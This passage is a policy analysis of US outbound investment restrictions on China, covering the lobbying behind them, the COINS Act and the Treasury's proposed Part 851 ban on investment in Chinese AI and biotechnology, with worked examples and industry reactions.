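McHenry proposed instead that the Treasury's sanctions office name dangerous companies and stop Americans from investing in them. Thomas Feddo, an adviser to companies on national security rules, told McHenry's committee that with a list, investors know immediately which companies are off limits, while sector rules have to keep up with fast-changing technology. Griswold and colleagues called sanctions alone "piecemeal and backwards-looking." Kilcrease pointed out that listing a company takes time, and that a listed company can change its name or move work to a partner.

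McHenry argued that investment restrictions don't work, citing SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. He wrote that after the Treasury put SMIC on its list of Chinese military-industrial companies, SMIC's research spending rose 15% and its gross profit 65%. But that list is an entity-based control, which is the type of measure McHenry preferred. If SMIC's profits prove anything about investment limits, they are evidence against his alternative at least as much as against sector rules.

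They probably prove little about either. A worldwide chip shortage raised prices and demand in 2021 and 2022, and SMIC might have grown even faster without the restrictions. It was also a large listed company with access to Chinese capital, so the theory behind the outbound program would not predict much harm from losing American shareholders.

By October 2024 McHenry had accepted part of the Treasury's approach. In the House Financial Services Committee's *McHenry Statement on Treasury's Outbound Investment Final Rule* (2024), he praised the Part 850 rule as "a targeted effort" and welcomed its exception for public securities, but he remained "skeptical of a sectoral approach." Barr, whose 2023 bill had relied on sanctions, went further and combined them with sectoral restrictions in the FIGHT China Act.

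Brian Reissaus, a former senior CFIUS official who had worked on Biden's order, sensibly advised Barr at the July 2025 hearing to decide whether the problem is any American investment or only "smart money," meaning investment that brings expertise. A list works reasonably well for cutting off known military suppliers, but the start-ups it misses matter most if the concern is expertise.

### The cost of compliance

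The National Venture Capital Association called the planned rules a "regulatory tax" because a venture fund would have to ask every company it backed, including American ones, about its technology and its Chinese owners, even though the rules would almost never apply. To reduce this burden, the association asked the Treasury for standard contract language and sample questions. It also wanted an exemption for small direct stakes, perhaps below 10%, that gave the investor no rights in the company.

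This cost is probably modest for most deals, since NVCA reported that standard terms it had written for CFIUS made similar checks simpler. Checks are harder for companies with layers of indirect Chinese ownership, because a new investor has no contract with the earlier investors and can't easily question them. NVCA also worried about start-ups founded in the United States by Chinese students. That concern remained under the Part 850 rule, because its ownership test covers some companies outside China.

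Roger Williams, a Texas Republican, complained at the 2025 hearing that investors had to judge deals themselves without a published list. ICI offered a practical compromise in which the Treasury could publish an incomplete list of covered companies and keep the sector rules for the rest. That would save investors repeated work without exempting every company missing from the list.

### What the lobbying changed

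The lobbyists' largest success was probably the removal of the broad review committee after the 2022 business campaign. They weren't solely responsible, since some senators and the Biden administration also wanted a narrower measure.

The exceptions for public securities and passive fund stakes predate the 2025 lobbying. The Treasury's 2023 outline proposed one for limited partners, and ICI (2024) endorsed one for public securities in response to a proposal that already included it. The FIGHT China Act had exemptions for securities and limited partners when Cornyn introduced it in March 2025, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Prohibiting US Investments in Covered Chinese Technologies*. Later lobbying may have helped keep them in the final text.

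There is better evidence that lobbying influenced the details of the Treasury's rule. The Institutional Limited Partners Association (ILPA), which represents investors in private funds, said the 2024 draft adopted several of its recommendations, including an exception for smaller stakes in foreign funds. The Chamber also said the draft reflected its feedback. Lobbies have a reason to claim success to their members, but the Treasury did publish terms they had asked for, and Congress later built on the rule.

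Some other provisions of the Act match requests from business. According to Covington's *FY26 NDAA Outbound Investment Provisions Overview* (2025), the Act provides for advisory opinions, which the Chamber had requested, and a public database of covered companies, which resembles ICI's proposal. Barr had also wanted a clear "red light/green light" system, so the match doesn't prove that either group was responsible for these provisions.

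The Act is looser than the Part 850 rule in one respect. Sidley's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025 Updates* (2026) explains that Americans who direct a foreign entity's investments no longer have to keep it from taking limited-partner stakes in non-US funds. It is unclear who asked for this change. Venture firms did not get the general exemption for small, passive direct stakes that NVCA sought. Baker McKenzie's *President Trump Signs COINS Act Codifying and Expanding Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026) notes that the Act exempts deals whose value the Treasury considers too small to matter. That exemption may still give venture firms part of what they wanted.

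## What does the Act require, and what has the Treasury proposed under it?

The COINS Act requires Americans to report certain investments in sensitive technologies and lets the Treasury ban some of them. The Treasury largely decides how far the ban goes. On October 22, 2026, it proposed a much wider ban than the one in the Part 850 rule. Under the proposal, Americans could no longer make private investments in any Chinese company that develops AI, however small its models, or in much of Chinese biotechnology. The final rule is due by March 13, 2027.

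### What Congress required and what it left open

The Act added a new title to the Defense Production Act of 1950, at 50 U.S.C. 4581–4589. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *Prohibition on investments* (2025), the Treasury Secretary "may prohibit" Americans from knowingly making covered investments in a prohibited technology. Under the notification section, also published by Counsel Stack, the Secretary "shall issue regulations" within 450 days that require investors to report a deal within 30 days of completing it. If the Secretary decides not to ban investment in a prohibited technology, investors must report it instead. Congress therefore required disclosure but left bans to the Secretary's discretion, so a future Secretary could turn the bans into reporting duties by changing the regulations.

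The Act names six countries and five fields: semiconductors, AI, quantum technology, high-performance computing and hypersonic systems. After consulting congressional committees and taking public comment, the Treasury Secretary can add other technologies that would help a country of concern's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. *US Treasury proposes barring new US private investment* (2026), from the brain-computer interface trade news site Inside BCI, explains that the Treasury is using this power to add biotechnology. Under the FIGHT China Act, the Treasury could not have banned investment in a new field on its own.

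The Act also covers more companies outside China. Part 850 usually covers such a company only if Chinese persons own at least half of it or if it depends heavily on covered Chinese firms. The Act adds companies under Chinese "direction or control," so a company could be covered if a Chinese shareholder has a small stake and a contract giving it power over the management.

Most of the existing exceptions, penalties and waivers remain, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026). The Act provides for confidential feedback to investors and for advisory opinions on how to read the regulations, though Skadden expects the opinions to be narrow. The Treasury has the burden of proof when it accuses someone of making a banned investment. The Treasury must also set up a process for finding deals that nobody reported.

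A separate part of the Act lets the president impose sanctions on individual Chinese companies. The president may use IEEPA powers to stop Americans from buying significant amounts of a company's shares or debt if the company knowingly has significant operations in China's defense or surveillance technology sector. These sanctions could reach publicly traded shares, which the main program mostly exempts, but they apply only to China. By December 18, 2026, and every year after, the president must tell Congress whether any company on the Treasury's existing list of Chinese military-industrial companies meets this test.

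Congress authorized $150 million for the Treasury in each of the first two fiscal years after enactment, but it has to appropriate the money separately. Skadden noted in January 2026 that the Treasury had requested authority to hire seven people and less than $10 million for the program. The Act expires on December 18, 2032, seven years after enactment, unless Congress renews it.

### The proposed ban on AI investments

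Part 850 sorts AI deals by the system's purpose and the computing power used to train it. The proposed Part 851 rule would drop both tests and ban investment in any covered company that develops an AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). The proposal uses the terms "super intelligence" and "SI", the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the ban isn't limited to machines that outperform people. The research firm Rhodium Group reads the definition as including anything that runs on a model, such as software agents, industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones.

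Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, which makes it hard to identify advanced models with any single threshold. Developers keep getting more out of the same amount of computing power, so a fixed limit lets through more capable models every year. An investor may also have to rely mostly on the start-up's own account of how much computing power it used.

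Suppose a US venture fund wants to buy a $20 million stake in a private Beijing start-up. The start-up trained a model to answer customers' questions for online shops. The training took 10^22 operations, roughly a thirtieth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

Under Part 850, the fund is a U.S. person, the start-up is based in China, and buying private shares is a covered deal. But the model has no military, surveillance or other listed use, and its training took only a tenth of the 10^23 operations that would trigger a report. The start-up is therefore not a covered foreign person, so the fund can invest without telling the Treasury. Under the proposal, the start-up is covered simply because it develops an AI system, so the fund can't invest.

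The result for a similar start-up with a larger model would change under Part 850 but not under the proposal:

| Operations used to train the customer-service model | Part 850 rule | Proposed Part 851 rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^22 | No ban and no report | Banned |
| 10^24 | Report within 30 days after the deal | Banned |
| 10^26 | Banned | Banned |

If the fund went ahead anyway, it could owe up to $40 million, assuming the final rule kept the current maximum penalty of twice the deal's value. The proposal is not retroactive, the law firm Wiley notes in *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), so the fund could legally complete the purchase before the new rule takes effect. Once the rule is in effect, the fund could still buy the start-up's shares on a stock exchange if the start-up listed them.

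A smaller stake would not help the fund. Wiseman and Tang reported for the Associated Press that the rule would apply only to investments above $50,000, but Inside BCI reports that this minimum covers only deals that investors have to report. Inside BCI is probably right, since it describes the two tiers separately and in more detail, while the AP story gives the figure in a single sentence about the whole rule. If so, an American who put $10,000 directly into the Beijing start-up would break the law. Amidi would have been fined even with the minimum, because it invested about $92,000.

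### Manus and the question of where a company is based

A Chinese start-up can move its registration abroad while keeping much of its business in China. The best-known case is Manus, an AI start-up funded by the American venture firm Benchmark Capital. Rhodium Group writes that the Treasury struggled to justify its review of the investment after Manus moved its legal home to Singapore.

To address this, the proposal expands the definition of a company's "principal place of business" to include the place where its main business activities happen, whatever it calls its headquarters. A start-up with a Singapore address and its engineers in Beijing would probably be covered. If the engineers moved to Singapore too, the test of direction or control could still apply, because it covers companies whose management can be directed by a Chinese official body, company, citizen or permanent resident,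 whether by owning votes, by contract "or otherwise." The broader definition of AI would also help the Treasury, since it includes software agents, the kind of product that Manus sells.

The location test is a sensible fix, because Part 850 is too easy to avoid if a company only has to change its address. Rhodium Group notes that the test would also cover many Chinese biotech companies registered in the Cayman Islands. The control test is riskier because, read literally, it could cover a British start-up whose chief executive is a Chinese citizen, even if the company has no business in China and no Chinese shareholders. The Treasury could narrow the control test in the final rule and still cover cases like Manus.

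The Treasury's proposal lists five countries of concern and leaves out Venezuela. Inside BCI and Wiley both report the shorter list, but neither gives a reason for it. The Act named Venezuela only under Nicolás Maduro, who lost power in January 2026, so the Treasury probably thinks the country no longer qualifies.

### Biotechnology, chips and new duties

For biotechnology, the Treasury has proposed a ban with no reporting tier. The ban would cover companies that use biological systems to make or modify medicines, including vaccines, antibodies, and cell and gene therapies, or to make biofuels, explosives, dangerous toxins and new materials. It would also cover brain-computer interfaces, gene-sequencing technology, laboratory automation and some manufacturing equipment. Rhodium Group had expected the Treasury to start by requiring reports, learn where the risks were, and ban at most a few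 fields with clear military uses.

The Treasury cites concerns about biological weapons, brain-computer interfaces, the security of American supply chains, and China's efforts to build its own versions of technologies with military or surveillance uses. These concerns apply much more clearly to some items on the list than to others. Investment in a company that develops dangerous toxins is an obvious concern, but most new cancer drugs have little to do with weapons or surveillance, so the case for restricting investment in ordinary medicines depends mainly on supply-chain security. The Treasury acknowledges that restrictions could harm public health or American businesses, and it has asked for comments on how to target them.

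The proposal keeps two tiers for semiconductor investments, banned and reportable, but adds to both. According to Rhodium Group, the ban would extend to high-bandwidth memory (fast memory used with AI chips), chips hardened against radiation, some inputs for deep-ultraviolet chipmaking machines, and optical parts for AI data centers. Investments in companies that make any other chip would remain reportable, as would investments in testing equipment and equipment for making older kinds of chip.

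A reportable deal would become a banned one if the target, or one of its affiliates or subsidiaries, were on the Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies or a forthcoming government list of biotechnology companies of concern. Since the proposal already bans AI and biotech deals, these lists would matter most for ordinary chips. An investor in a company that packages simple chips would also have to check whether the company's affiliates and subsidiaries are listed. The Act provides for a public database of covered companies, but the Treasury does not intend to publish one for now.

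The proposal would give Americans who work at foreign firms a new duty to report deals. Under Part 850, an American executive at a European fund only has to stay out of banned deals. The proposal would also require the executive to report any reportable deal they knowingly direct, even though the fund itself has no duty to report. The fund might prefer to keep Americans off such deals.

### Reactions

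The proposal is already affecting biotech investment. Mike Dybbs, a partner at the investment firm Samsara BioCapital, had spent months discussing a joint venture with a Chinese company and is now considering other arrangements. He said investors can't decide how to structure a deal until they see the final rules, and that the uncertainty is "slowing down a number of deals," according to China Money Network's *China Biotech Deals Face Uncertainty as Proposed US Curbs Reshape Investment* (2026). Some of the slowdown comes from Beijing's own controls on exports of several biopharmaceutical technologies, which it announced on October 16, less than a week before the Treasury's proposal.

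The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, the main drug industry lobby, wants the rule to focus on "true national security concerns," such as advances that could become bioweapons. Jeffrey Gerrish, a former US trade official, agrees in *Trump can strengthen US biotech by getting restrictions right* (2026) that China's rise in biotech is a threat, but calls the ban "overly broad." He writes that nearly half of the new molecules that entered human trials in the first half of 2025 came from Chinese companies, up from 17% a decade earlier. He argues that cutting Americans off from that research would hurt the United States while barely slowing China.

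The rule would still let American companies license Chinese drugs, so it would cut off less than this suggests. Liu (2026), in *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions*, described this as a measured relief for drugmakers. The consultancy Arcstone Strategy Group examined 56 large licensing deals involving China since January 2025 and found at least nine with structures that could face scrutiny. Most of the big companies' deals would therefore probably survive, while venture funds would lose more because they usually want shares. But a licensing deal with a large American drugmaker also brings a Chinese company money and prestige, so the exemption would still let American companies help Chinese biotech in much the same way as an investment does.

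Ma Ya, a partner at the law firm Freshfields, expects European firms to gain an advantage in competing for Chinese biotech assets. This is the old objection that other investors will replace the Americans. It is especially strong for medicines because they have eager buyers in many rich countries. Rhodium Group thinks the administration will press its trading partners to adopt matching limits.

Supporters think Washington should have examined what American money pays for sooner. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a US advisory body, backs the proposal and says that China has financed the sector to control global drug supplies. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Wiseman and Tang that Washington is using the rule to tell markets it is watching which capabilities US capital helps build. Ryan Majerus, a former US trade official now at the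 law firm King & Spalding, called the rule the first step in a fairly long process that would probably bring tougher enforcement.

China's Commerce Ministry expressed "firm opposition" to the proposal on October 24, according to Xinhua's *China voices firm opposition to U.S. proposal to expand outbound investment curbs* (2026). It called the proposal discriminatory and said it went against what the two countries' leaders had agreed. The ministry reserved the right to respond but named no countermeasure.

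### Is a ban on all AI investment broader than it needs to be?

The Act directs the Treasury to keep compliance simple and cheap and to choose "the least burdensome alternative that achieves regulatory objectives." This instruction is fairly weak because the Secretary "should" follow it "to the extent practicable" while protecting national security, so a court would probably give the Treasury wide discretion.

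A flat ban is simple because investors would no longer have to find out how a Chinese start-up trained its model or what its customers might do with it. A fund with no interest in Chinese AI would lose almost nothing, but for funds that do want to invest, a ban is the most burdensome option available.

Whether a milder rule would work depends on the Treasury's goal. If it wants to keep American expertise away from the whole Chinese AI industry, because people who learn to build chatbots can later build military systems, only a broad ban would work. But the Act's test for adding technologies is whether they enable military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, and a small customer-service model contributes little to any of these.

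One milder option would be to keep the ban for large models and sensitive uses and require reports on all other AI investments. The Treasury would then learn about deals below its current threshold without blocking them. It knows little about these deals today because Part 850 does not require reports on small models with ordinary uses. The roughly 100 notifications it has received are therefore poor evidence about the start-ups in which the proposal would newly ban investment.

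The treatment of chips also makes the AI ban harder to defend. A US fund could invest in a Chinese maker of ordinary chips, which can end up in weapons, as long as the company and its affiliates were on none of the lists and the fund reported the deal. The same fund could not invest in the customer-service start-up at all. The Treasury might answer that a company can repurpose software faster than it can convert a chip factory, and that small models keep getting more capable. That would justify watching small AI companies closely, but it is a weak reason to ban every investment in them before trying a reporting requirement.
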